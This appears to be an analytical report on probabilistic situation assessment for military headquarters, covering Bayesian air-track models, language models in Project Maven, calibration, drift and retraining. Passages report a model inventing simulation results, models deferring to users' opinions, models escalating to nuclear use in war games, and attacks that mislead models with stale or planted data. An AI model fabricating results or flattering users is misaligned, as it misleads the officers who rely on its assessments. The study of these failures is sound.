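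Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes this account. Maven's data fusion and damage assessment predate large language models, so Claude looks like an add-on. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, the article says that Claude helps to synchronise the other modules, rather like a sophisticated interface, and does not directly recommend targets. The accounts may differ less than they seem to. If an officer asks Claude for the missile batteries in a sector and Claude passes the request to another module, observers could disagree about whether Claude produced the list or only fetched it.

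*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists the targeting tasks that AI tools support, including object recognition, courses of action and estimates of collateral damage. It does not attribute any of them to Claude, and it calls the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear. Klare, Defense One and RUSI do not report which version of Claude the Maven system used, what instructions Claude had, whether it wrote probabilities, or how many of its suggestions officers rejected. Without those facts, outsiders cannot judge how good its assessments were. Klare also reports that the US military has since barred Anthropic and recruited other suppliers, including OpenAI, so even a good record for Claude would not show how well its replacement performs.

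### Computed and written probabilities

Anyone can trace the 76% in the air-track example back to its prior and two likelihood ratios. But when a language model writes "76%", it generates the number as text, just as it generates the words around it. It generates the accompanying explanation the same way, so the explanation may not describe how the model produced the number.

| What a reviewer may want to check | Probability computed from a stated model | Probability written by a language model |
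|---|---|---|
| The starting probability | A number anyone can read and dispute | Usually absent unless the prompt asks for it |
| The weight of one report | A likelihood ratio | A sentence of explanation, which may be wrong |
| The effect of removing a report | Recalculate and compare | Ask again without it, though the answer may also change by chance |
| The cause of an error | A bad number, a missing link or a missing hypothesis | Often impossible to locate |

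The probabilities that language models write do not reliably obey the rules of probability. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models related questions about future events and checked the answers for contradictions, such as giving 60% to one outcome and 50% to its opposite. When each question went into a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios contained a contradiction for almost every model and rule of probability tested. When the questions shared one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Two officers who question the same model in separate chats may therefore get answers that cannot both be right.

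Filbry and colleagues also tested how well models update probabilities on new evidence. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein, gave the models a prior and the exact probability rules for each laboratory test, and compared the models' posteriors with the correct ones. Models that had to answer immediately did badly, but recent models such as Gemma 4 31B came close to the exact answer when they could generate intermediate reasoning. In a harder version that needed a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but had no way to run it, and reported made-up simulation results. When it could run Python code, it wrote a proper simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

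So a language model with a code tool can do the arithmetic, but a convincing description of a calculation doesn't prove that the model performed it. Filbry and colleagues also gave the models every likelihood, and a headquarters seldom has them all. Real watches last longer than six laboratory tests, and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' agreement with Bayesian updating decayed over long interactions. Even correct updating may not be enough. In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were better at inferring hidden facts but not reliably better at predicting what would happen next.

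### Calibration

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and how often the answers turn out right, with zero being perfect. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an error of 0.093 for the probabilities written by a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters, which was overconfident when it gave probabilities above 50%. The researchers also trained a simple readout of the model's internal state, which had an error of 0.044. Both were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Evidently, the written probabilities left out some of the model's information about its own reliability. On questions from another news source, Al Jazeera, the errors rose to 0.178 for the written probabilities and 0.140 for the readout, so neither calibration record can safely be assumed to hold in a new theatre.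 The readout also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model usually lack.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, studied how far one new sentence moves the probability a language model gives to a statement. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water festival nearby should make rain less likely. Jhang tested 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on everyday statements for which human annotators had recorded the right direction of change. The average change was in the right direction for all 15, and ranged from 16 to 29 percentage points.

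Jhang then changed the introduction from "Here is something else you learned" to "Someone said that". This reduced the movement in 13 configurations, but only by 2 to 9 points. The models seem to have given anonymous hearsay much of the weight of an established fact, which is worrying for anyone who wants to use them to read informants' reports. The annotators recorded only directions, so Jhang did not claim that the movements were too large or too small.

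The models' answers also clustered at the ends of the scale. This limits updating, since an estimate already at 100% cannot rise with further support. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of extreme answers in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points, but in some it also made the estimates much less responsive to new information.

Using words instead of numbers does not solve the problem. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), language models rank expressions such as "unlikely" in much the same order as people do, but assign them inflated probabilities. Larger models did not reliably do better. If a patrol writes "possibly armoured" and a language model converts that into a number, the staff should keep the patrol's own words next to the number.

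### Combining the two

A staff can use a language model to read reports and a separate, explicit model to weigh the evidence. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for forecasting. In each call, the language model receives the question and a single document. It returns labels for how strongly the document supports each outcome and identifies the document's underlying source. Fixed rules turn the labels into likelihoods. The software keeps one document per source and uses Bayes' rule to update a separately chosen prior.

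Chen and colleagues compared this approach with asking the same language model to read everything and write a forecast. The approach improved accuracy by 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points for all five models tested, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. On a subset of the questions, it also reduced calibration error from 0.184 to 0.088. Removing the grouping by source raised the error to 0.158, because the software then counted repeated stories several times. Removing the prior raised it to 0.213, worse than the plain language model.

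A reviewer can delete any document from this system and see exactly how much the forecast changes. However, its grouping simply applies the "count each source once" rule, which Shao and colleagues found less accurate than counting every report when the reports shared only a few errors. If the language model misreads a document, the explicit model will also give the wrong input its full weight in the forecast.

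Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, got the opposite result on accuracy. Murphy's system searches the web, and after each search the language model rewrites a short summary of the evidence and revises its probability. For 80 questions, Murphy also calculated probabilities from the same evidence using Bayes' rule, with Gemini 3 Flash rating from 0 to 10 how typical each batch of search results would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the language model's own probabilities scored 70.4, while the best version using Bayes' rule scored 65.7, even though Murphy had tuned its weighting on those same 80 questions.

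The two experiments differ in several ways. Chen and colleagues asked about one document at a time, while Murphy's raw batches averaged more than 7,500 characters, and it is hard to judge how "typical" a pile of web pages is. Murphy's language model also revised its estimate step by step, whereas the one Chen and colleagues used for comparison read everything at once. Still, an explicit calculation with poor likelihoods can do worse than a language model's unaided judgement. The argument for combining language models with explicit calculation therefore depends more on being able to check the result than on accuracy.

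For the air track, a sensible approach is to have the language model extract "no reply" with a pointer to the sentence it came from, and to take the likelihood from transponder records. Where no records exist, a language model's likelihood is one more expert guess, so the staff should label it as a guess and try a range of values.

### Outdated and conflicting documents

An accurate report can become outdated before anyone reads it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the official answer had changed. They asked models each question first without a document and then with an outdated one, and counted how many correct answers became wrong. With no instruction to trust the document, 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's became wrong. Telling the models to follow the document raised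 the figures to 66% and 75%. An outdated document also overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

Ahmed and colleagues then took 50 cases and changed only the date of the question, so that the old document was sometimes still valid and sometimes not. The dates alone made little difference to the answers. When the text also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. These are older models, but adding such a statement is easy.

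Databases often store the date a document was downloaded alongside the document's own date. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the download date misleads models. The researchers gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date. In one example, the older version placed an ice-hockey player in Columbus and the newer one placed him in Boston. The researchers swapped only the download dates, so that the older page's download date matched the date in the question. The share of correct answers fell by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open-weight models, including Phi-4 and Qwen3.5-35B. In a smaller follow-up, telling the models to ignore download dates barely helped.

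Reasoning reduced the loss for Qwen3.5 from 30 points to 11, and Oh and colleagues found only small effects in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. This problem may therefore be disappearing in the strongest models. A headquarters that runs a smaller open-weight model on its own computers would still be exposed to it, for instance when it has just downloaded a satellite image taken five years ago.

Removing out-of-date text before the language model reads it is safer than warning the model about it. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek v3.2 on 312 questions about legal provisions that had changed over time. The models often used the recent version of a law when an earlier one applied, and the most effective remedy was restricting the search to texts in force on the relevant date.

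Information about enemy positions has no official expiry date, so the staff has to set its own limits by type of object, perhaps hours for a mobile launcher and years for a bridge. Someone also has to make sure that corrections reach the language model. Whatever part Maven played in the case of the school in Minab, an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019 in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder.

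### Agreement with the user

Language models tend to agree with the person asking, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If an officer writes "I think this is the start of an attack, please assess", the answer may partly reflect the officer's own view. The answer then looks like a second opinion, and the officer counts the same judgement twice.

The evidence here is more indirect than for outdated text. Jhang cites a 2026 experiment by Bajaj and Tiganj in which models deferred more readily to an earlier answer when it was labeled as coming from a human expert. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) proposes testing models on artificial data with a known answer, to see whether their conclusions change when the analyst frames the task differently. It warns that the most capable models may be less stable, so choosing a model by benchmark scores could make this problem worse. CSET adds that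 language models can invent justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

None of this measures how far a commander's opinion shifts a military assessment. A staff can measure that by submitting the same reports with no opinion, with "I think it is hostile" and with "I think it is civil", several times each. Systems like the one Chen and colleagues built give the model only one document per call, which offers some protection as long as nobody puts the officer's view in the question.

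### Simulated crises

Several researchers have asked language models to make the decisions in an imaginary crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

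Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, although the deadline games also had different storylines. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

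Payne's data on prediction are more relevant to situation assessment than the escalation figures. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 systematically underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be. In one deadline game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint and predicted that it would launch a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. The models relied on a learned pattern of behaviour after the conditions had changed.

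Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) reached a milder result with a different design in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, to recommend one option from a short list. They ran every prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but recommended nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

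The two sets of figures are less contradictory than they look. Payne counted games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, and games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of games of that length. Escalation by Payne's opponents and the deadlines probably contributed to the large remaining gap.

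The researchers also disagree about method. Payne objected that earlier studies, many of which asked for a single decision, could not show how reputation and learning affect a crisis. Jensen and colleagues objected that earlier nuclear studies used invented countries and did not separate a model's tendencies from the effects of a particular wording or run. Their own results support the concern about single runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's tournament had only 21 games, so its percentages could change noticeably if someone repeated it.

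Jensen and colleagues also changed which country the model was advising and kept the rest of the scenario the same. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. A country's name can therefore change the advice even when the reported facts are identical, and a staff can test for this directly. Jensen and colleagues pointed out that the difference isn't necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

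These simulations are most useful as a guide to testing a staff aid, by varying deadlines, country names and wording and by repeating runs. They can't show how often an aid would mislead a headquarters. The models chose actions, whereas an aid that only assesses the situation estimates what is happening, and no officer was there to question or ignore the advice. Neither study had people play the same scenarios, so nobody knows whether human players would have been more restrained. Payne cites a 2024 study of a US–China crisis in which earlier models were more aggressive than national security experts, but that result is weak evidence about current models. Jensen and colleagues add that a system in service has its own instructions, documents and tools, and may behave differently from the bare models they tested.

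## Revising the model during an operation

A model finished before an operation describes conditions at that time. Once the operation starts, units move, jamming comes and goes, and the enemy changes tactics. The staff can respond with a state update, a parameter update or a structural change, each of which can go wrong in a different way.

### State updates and ageing evidence

A state update has two steps, as in the earlier example of an aircraft that is either patrolling or attacking. Prediction moves the last estimate forward in time, using the chances of switching between states. Correction then adjusts that estimate according to how likely the newest report would be in each state.

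Prediction also makes old evidence lose weight. Suppose a friendly pilot sees the aircraft open its weapons bay, which raises the probability of an attack to 0.95, and then everyone loses sight of it. As before, 10% of attackers break off between radar sweeps and 5% of patrolling aircraft start an attack. Software that skipped the prediction step would still show 0.95 however many sweeps passed. With prediction, the probability falls to 0.45 after ten sweeps and 0.36 after twenty. It levels off at one third, where the probability that the aircraft is attacking and breaks off equals the probability that it is patrolling and starts an attack. By then the pilot's sighting no longer affects the estimate.

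Records of fixed sites go out of date more slowly, but they can stay in a database for decades. Suppose 2% of listed sites change use each year and nobody corrects the list. After ten years, about 82% of the records (0.98¹⁰) are still correct, and nothing in the records shows which ones are wrong. If a planner picks 20 of them, the chance that all 20 are correct is under 2%. The record for the school site in Minab was out of date in this way.

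Software that gives every type of record the same shelf life can also rank old records wrongly. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives the example of a patient's file with a 160-day-old genetic test, which is still valid, and blood pressure readings about 100 days old, which are useless. The software ranks the readings above the genetic test if every record has a shelf life of 90 days. When each type of record has its own shelf life, the genetic test ranks second of four entries and the readings score zero.

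The staff should keep expired entries and mark them as expired. *Digitalizing Uncertain Information* (2025) recommends that an intelligence store identify what is current and preserve what analysts previously took to be current. Otherwise nobody can work out later what the staff believed when it made a decision.

Requiring several sources to agree also makes the evidence older. Monzon Baeza (2026), in *Decision Age*, calculated how much older. An alarm that needs several sensors has to wait for the slowest one it requires. If *n* similar sensors each report every *P* seconds with a delay of *d*, and the rule requires *k* of them, the average age of the evidence is

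*d* + *P* × *k* / (*n* + 1)

In a simulated port with six different sensors, including a radar, cameras and a drone, the evidence was on average 0.75 seconds old when any one sensor was enough and 7.10 seconds old when all six had to agree. A fast patrol craft covers 100 metres in about 6.5 seconds. The evidence was never older than that when four sensors had to agree, but it was older than that 14% of the time with five and 62% of the time with six.

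Faster communications would have made little difference, because transmission delays accounted for only 13% of the evidence's age under the five-sensor rule. Losing a fast sensor mattered much more, because when one camera failed, the rule needed all five remaining sensors, including the slow drone feed, and the evidence was again too old 62% of the time. Monzon Baeza recommends calculating an age limit from the threat's speed and capping the probability that the evidence behind an alarm is older than that limit. Checking this requires each report to include the time of the observation, because a time stamp added after processing makes old evidence look newer than it is.

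### Parameter updates: counting new cases

The simplest way to update a probability is to count cases. Suppose the 0.05 in the air-track example came from records in which 5 of 100 civil aircraft failed to reply to the coded query. A Beta distribution describes the uncertainty about the true rate using two counts, here 5 failures and 95 replies. Its mean *m* is 5/100, and its variance is *m*(1 − *m*)/(*s* + 1), where *s* is the number of cases, here 100, so the standard deviation is about 0.02. Each new case adds 1 to either the failures or the replies.

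Expert opinion can enter the model as imaginary cases. In *aHUGIN*, first published in 1992, Olesen, Lauritzen and Jensen (2013) give the example of an expert who puts a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, probably at about 0.35. They treat this statement as equivalent to 90 cases, 31.5 of one kind and 58.5 of the other.

Suppose the enemy starts jamming, and 20 of the next 50 civil aircraft fail to reply. The model's assessment of a silent aircraft outside its lane then depends on how much weight the model still gives to earlier cases.

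| Treatment of the old cases | Civil aircraft failing to reply | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 5 of 100 = 0.05 | 19 | 0.76 |
| Pool old and new | 25 of 150 = 0.17 | 5.7 | 0.48 |
| Cut old counts to a fifth | 21 of 70 = 0.30 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| Use only the new cases | 20 of 50 = 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.28 |

Pooling would be right if conditions had stayed the same, but they changed, and the pooled rate of 0.17 describes neither the old period nor the new one. Cutting the old counts to a fifth gives 100 old cases the weight of 20. It also raises the standard deviation of the estimated rate from 0.03 to 0.05, which is appropriate because less of the staff's data is now relevant.

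The software that Olesen and colleagues describe can discount old cases automatically by multiplying their counts by a number slightly below 1 whenever a new case arrives. Multiplying by 0.99 limits the memory to the equivalent of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 cases, and 0.999 limits it to 1,000. They tested this on 10,000 simulated patients, with smoking becoming steadily rarer. Without discounting, the estimated share of smokers lagged behind the decline. With a memory of 1,000 cases, the estimate was almost right, and with 100 it fluctuated strongly around the right value.

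Discounting suits gradual change. If jamming switches on and off, any single rate will be wrong much of the time. A better approach is to change the model's structure by adding a jamming variable and keeping separate counts, so that the model uses a rate of 0.40 when there is jamming and 0.05 when there isn't.

Counting also depends on observing the right things. In another test, Olesen and colleagues gave the software four facts about each patient, including smoking and breathlessness, but no diagnoses. It learned the overall link between smoking and breathlessness correctly, but only because it overestimated how many smokers had bronchitis and this error was offset by an underestimate of how often bronchitis caused breathlessness. Likewise, if a staff never finds out which silent aircraft were hostile, its model can match the reports well and still be wrong about the enemy.

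### Structural changes: finding a missing hypothesis

New counts cannot help if the model lacks the true explanation. In *Conflict and Surprise* (2013, first published in 1991), Laskey gives the example of electronic interference that puts "ghost targets" on a radar screen. Threat-assessment software whose model does not include such interference will treat the ghosts as aircraft.

Evidence that is very improbable under the model suggests that the model may be wrong. But when there are many variables, every exact combination of values is improbable, so Laskey compares the model with a deliberately crude alternative, called a straw model. The surprise index is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the evidence's probability under the straw model to its probability under the model being tested. If the tested model is right, the chance of an index above *K* is less than 2⁻ᴷ.

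In the air-track model, 6.8% of all tracks fail to reply. Suppose five new tracks in a row are silent. Because the model treats tracks as independent, it gives this a probability of 0.068⁵, or about 1.5 in a million. A straw model in which half of all tracks are silent gives 1 in 32, about 21,000 times higher. The surprise index is 14.4. If the model were right, an index this high would occur less than once in 16,000 such checks. Something is missing from the model, but the index does not show what. It could be jamming, ghost targets, a group of friendly drones, or a coordinated raid, which would also break the assumption that tracks are independent.

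A high index can also come from a rare event that the model already covers. Laskey suggested looking for independent evidence of such an event. For example, if the model includes a fault in the defenders' own query equipment, a technician can check for one, and finding it would explain the silence without a new hypothesis. Laskey also proposed attaching "rebuttals" to each probability table, which are conditions under which its numbers do not apply. If "jamming in the sector" were attached to the civil non-reply rate, the first report of jamming would prompt a review, and the staff would not have to wait for 50 flights. Ben-Bassat similarly based new hypotheses on whatever the evidence had left unexplained.

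Software can update a model's numbers more easily than its structure. *Sequential Update of Bayesian Network Structure* (Friedman, 2013), also from the 1990s, called updating the numbers a standard technique and updating the structure an open problem. Adding a hypothesis also affects the old counts. If some of the "civil" aircraft in the records were friendly drones, someone has to re-sort those records, or the drones' silence will keep inflating the rate of silence for civil aircraft.

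However, adding a variable is sometimes a state update rather than a structural change. Laskey and colleagues, for example, describe software that represents a newly reported platoon by copying its existing templates without changing them.

The most drastic structural change is to replace the whole model, as the US military has to do with Claude. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that President Trump gave federal agencies six months to make the change. It quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, as saying that integrating another company's model into classified systems takes a lot of work.

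### Retraining an image classifier in theatre

An image classifier, which labels objects in pictures, has too many internal numbers, or parameters, for anyone to edit individually. Developers instead collect correctly labeled images and run a training procedure that adjusts all the parameters together, which is called a parameter update. An update meant to correct how the classifier labels palm trees can also change how it labels trucks.

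Project Maven retrained its algorithms during operations, according to a 2018 report by C4ISRNET, a defence news site. When software mistook a palm tree for a person, for example, the analyst pressed a button marked "train AI". The system captured the video frames before and after the mistake and sent them out of the theatre. Labellers, some of them airmen waiting for security clearances, corrected the labels, and the developer retrained the algorithm and sent it back. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, said this took about a day or less, and that staff in Africa Command had retrained the first algorithm there six times in five days. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018), Floyd considered an "80 percent capability" good enough to start with.

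Moving a model to a new theatre can reduce its accuracy much more than occasional trouble with palm trees does. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, says that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. A 2024 news report carried by Nordot cites Bloomberg figures that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. These figures are now old, but they show how far accuracy can fall when the scenery changes. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, so a day of corrections can probably fix a recurring mistake but not prepare a classifier for the jungle.

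Local data does not guarantee success either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that developers first trained Maven's models for Somalia on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. Yet according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), the special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, although more than half of its detections were wrong.

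The number of revisions to a model doesn't measure how much it has improved. In *AI in Military C2-Systems*, van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues count 50 rounds of improvement to Maven during the war in Ukraine. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after its deployment there, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre.

Better detection may also do little to improve the assessment. Shabibi describes how Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed near the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said that they were farm workers going home, but the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. The label "vehicle" was correct for training the model, whether the men inside were civilians or fighters.

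Raven Sentry, an attack-warning model that US and allied intelligence staff used in Afghanistan from 2020 to 2021, is a documented case closer to situation assessment. Spahr (2024), who took part in the project, says in *Raven Sentry* that the model drew on 17 unclassified commercial sources, including satellite images, to estimate which district and provincial centres insurgents might attack. Analysts judged it about 70% accurate by October 2020. Analysts and engineers tuned it constantly because sources appeared, disappeared or changed format, and they had to teach newly arrived analysts about its weaknesses. Spahr concluded that an army can't buy such a model and expect it to work without constant maintenance.

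### Recognising drift

The most direct sign of drift is a rising error rate, but measuring errors requires ground truth, meaning facts established independently of the model. These may become available weeks later or never. Large changes, however, can be detected from few confirmed cases. If 5% of civil aircraft still failed to reply, a sample of 10 confirmed civil flights would include 4 or more that did not reply only about once in 1,000 samples.

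The inputs can be monitored immediately, for example by plotting the daily share of silent tracks. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) explains that such a detector triggers unnecessary retraining if it is too sensitive and leaves a failing model in use if it is not sensitive enough.

The right response depends on the type of change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes three.

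- In a covariate shift, the inputs look different, as when a model trained on daytime images runs at night. The classifier needs new images.
- In a label shift, the proportions of the types change but each type looks the same. If fewer aircraft are hostile, a new prior is enough.
- In a concept shift, the same inputs come to mean something else. If the enemy starts hiding launchers in an ordinary type of delivery truck, the staff needs newly confirmed cases. Monitoring the inputs would miss this change, because the traffic looks the same as before.

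A broken sensor can also look like drift. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, point out that retraining would then fit the model to the fault. They propose a separate check on the quality of incoming data that doesn't have to wait for ground truth. For the air track, the staff should rule out a fault in its own query equipment before concluding that civil aircraft have stopped replying.

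### Bad labels, planted data and forgotten cases

A model's mistakes can also end up in its training data. Suppose a developer has the 10,000 tracks from the air-track example but no ground truth. The developer labels as hostile the 201 tracks that were both silent and outside the lane, because the model gave each a 76% chance of being hostile, and labels the rest as civil. Only 152 of the 201 are hostile. A model refitted to these labels gives the next silent aircraft outside the lane an 81% chance of being hostile, although there is no new evidence. It also gives any aircraft that replies a zero chance, because no track labelled hostile had replied, although 10 of the 200 hostile aircraft did.

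If a model's confidence rises while the number of independently confirmed cases stays the same, it may be learning from its own output. Human approval doesn't necessarily prevent this. CSIS notes that Maven's users validate labels produced by AI, and Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly approving its conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A model trained on approvals like these would still mostly be learning from its own output. A correct warning can also lead to a false label. If a Raven Sentry warning led to extra patrols that kept insurgents away, the record would show a false alarm.

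Guesses about missing data cause a related error, which Olesen and colleagues call "false accuracy". Suppose nobody recorded whether 100 civil aircraft replied, and the software fills the gap with its own estimate, adding 5 failures and 95 replies. The estimated failure rate stays at 0.05, but it now appears to rest on 200 observed cases instead of 100. If jamming then stops 20 of the next 50 aircraft from replying, the pooled rate rises only to 0.12, whereas it would have risen to 0.17 without the added estimates.

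The enemy can deliberately supply bad data, and a model that adapts quickly is easier to mislead this way. Spahr expects adversaries to learn to trick AI systems and corrupt their inputs, and van Rijn and colleagues list such manipulation among the unsolved problems. In the air-track example, ten planted records of civil aircraft that did not reply would raise the civil non-reply rate from 5 in 100 to 15 in 110 and lower the track's probability of being hostile from 0.76 to 0.53. If the staff had already cut its old counts to a fifth so that the model adapted faster, the same ten records would lower the probability to 0.30.

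Without planting any false records, the enemy could jam civil transponders for a month, wait for the staff to correctly update the non-reply rate, and then send in silent attackers. Comparing the source and timing of the cases behind each update may expose planted records, but it will not expose this tactic, so the staff has to treat the jamming itself as possible preparation for an attack.

Discounting also gradually erases rare cases. Suppose the 2% prior came from 2 hostile aircraft in 100 tracks, and the model has a memory of 100 cases. After 200 civil flights in a row, the prior drops to 0.27%, and the probability that a silent aircraft outside its lane is hostile falls from 76% to 29%. Without discounting, it would fall only to 50%. The 29% figure is reasonable if the threat has receded, but not if the enemy is waiting. Olesen and colleagues' software lets developers switch off updating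 for chosen variables, which would keep the prior at 2% here.

Image classifiers have the same problem. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes training on a sliding window of recent data from training on the full history. A window that covers only a Ukrainian winter contains no desert images, so developers who use a sliding window should also keep a permanent set of rare and out-of-season images.

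### Different versions at different headquarters

Frequent updates can leave neighbouring headquarters with different models. If one has updated the non-reply rate to 0.30 and the other still uses 0.05, the first will put the chance that a particular aircraft is hostile at 34% and the second will put it at 76%. An officer who receives only the percentages may think that the second headquarters has better evidence.

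Some differences are intentional. Floyd told C4ISRNET that operators should be able to choose algorithms tailored to their region and set how confident the software must be before it shows a detection. If one operator chose 80% and another 20%, they could see different detections even when using the same version. The number of versions can also become hard to manage. According to *Point, click, destroy*, more than 1,500 algorithms were cut to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

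Each estimate should therefore include the model version, its settings and the time of the last report it used. Headquarters can also run the same few recorded tracks through their software every day. If the results differ, the models or their settings differ too.

### Continuous learning or reviewed releases

A model can be revised through continuous learning, which updates its parameters as cases arrive, or through periodic releases, in which developers collect and review the cases, then issue a new version on a schedule or after a drift alarm. Continuous learning reacts faster, but bad labels and planted records affect the model before anyone has reviewed them. It also makes testing difficult. For example, six retrainings in five days leave an average of 20 hours per version, including testing.

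Waiting to revise the model also carries a risk. When jamming silences 40% of civil aircraft, 392 of the 9,800 civil tracks in the example are both silent and outside the lane, as are 152 hostile tracks. Only 28% of the aircraft with both signs are then hostile, but the model will keep estimating the probability at 76% until the next release.

Sadeghian and colleagues compared policies of this kind on 13 data streams. Their cautious policy retrained the model only if it had detected drift, had enough labels and had measured a loss of accuracy. If labels were scarce, it kept the old model and alerted a person. Every new version went through a two-stage trial, and the policy restored the old version if the new one failed.

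The cautious policy did not perform best overall. When the penalty for one retraining was no higher than for one wrong prediction, frequent retraining gave better results, and removing the trial stage improved the results on 11 of the 13 streams. Retraining policies even outperformed the cautious policy on a stream chosen to test its handling of corrupted data. When the penalty for retraining was higher, the cautious policy beat three simpler policies on four streams, but only within limited ranges of that penalty. It also retrained less often before any real drift had begun, an eighth to a third as often as a policy that retrained at every alarm.

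These results are a reason not to assume that review is always worth the effort, but the scoring does not suit a headquarters well. It counted every wrong prediction equally, whereas mistaking an airliner for an attacker is far worse than sending a patrol to an empty field. Retraining a military model is also a much greater burden than one ordinary error, since it occupies labellers, developers and testers.

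Reviewed releases are therefore most justified for structural changes and retrained classifiers, where one revision can alter many outputs in ways that are hard to predict. A single rate is easier to control, so the staff could let software update the civil non-reply rate automatically between 0.02 and 0.40 if testers had already checked the model across that range. The software would count only aircraft whose identity someone had confirmed by other means. A rate outside those limits would stop the automatic updates and alert the analyst. Until the analyst found the cause, the operator would see a range for the track, such as 28% to 76%, instead of a single number.

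## Testing the model and approving each changed version

Automatic updates within tested limits are only as safe as the tests that set those limits, and every other revision needs its own tests. Someone has to check whether the new version's probabilities are accurate, and ideally someone else then decides whether it replaces the old version.

### Testing the parts, the judgements and the whole

A Bayesian network can give a correct answer while two of its tables are wrong. Suppose that in the air-track example 10% of civil aircraft fail to reply and 5% fly outside the lane, but the developer swapped the two figures when entering them. For an aircraft that does both, the errors cancel and the network's 76% is correct. For a silent aircraft inside its lane, the network gives 7.9% instead of 3.9%, and for one that replies from outside the lane, it gives 0.9% instead of 1.8%. Test scenarios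 built around obvious attackers, which are both silent and outside the lane, would never reveal the mistake, but comparing each table with the transponder and flight records would.

The code that joins the parts needs separate checks. If the model treats an aircraft's identity as fixed, entering the same reports in a different order should not change the final probability. Adding an unrelated unit on the other side of the theatre should not change it either. These checks don't need ground truth, so a staff can run thousands of them overnight. Testing a language model that extracts values from messages takes more work, because people first have to read a few hundred old messages and record the correct values.

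Some tables rest on expert judgement because nobody has records. A panel of other experts can review those tables, and each member should write down an estimate before seeing the model's figure or a colleague's, since people tend to drift towards a number they have seen. Suppose the panel's estimates of the civil non-reply rate run from 0.02 to 0.10. With the other figures unchanged, the silent aircraft outside its lane is then between 61% and 89% likely to be hostile. If the commander would do the same thing at either end of that range, the disagreement hardly matters. If the commander would act differently, the staff needs data more than further discussion.

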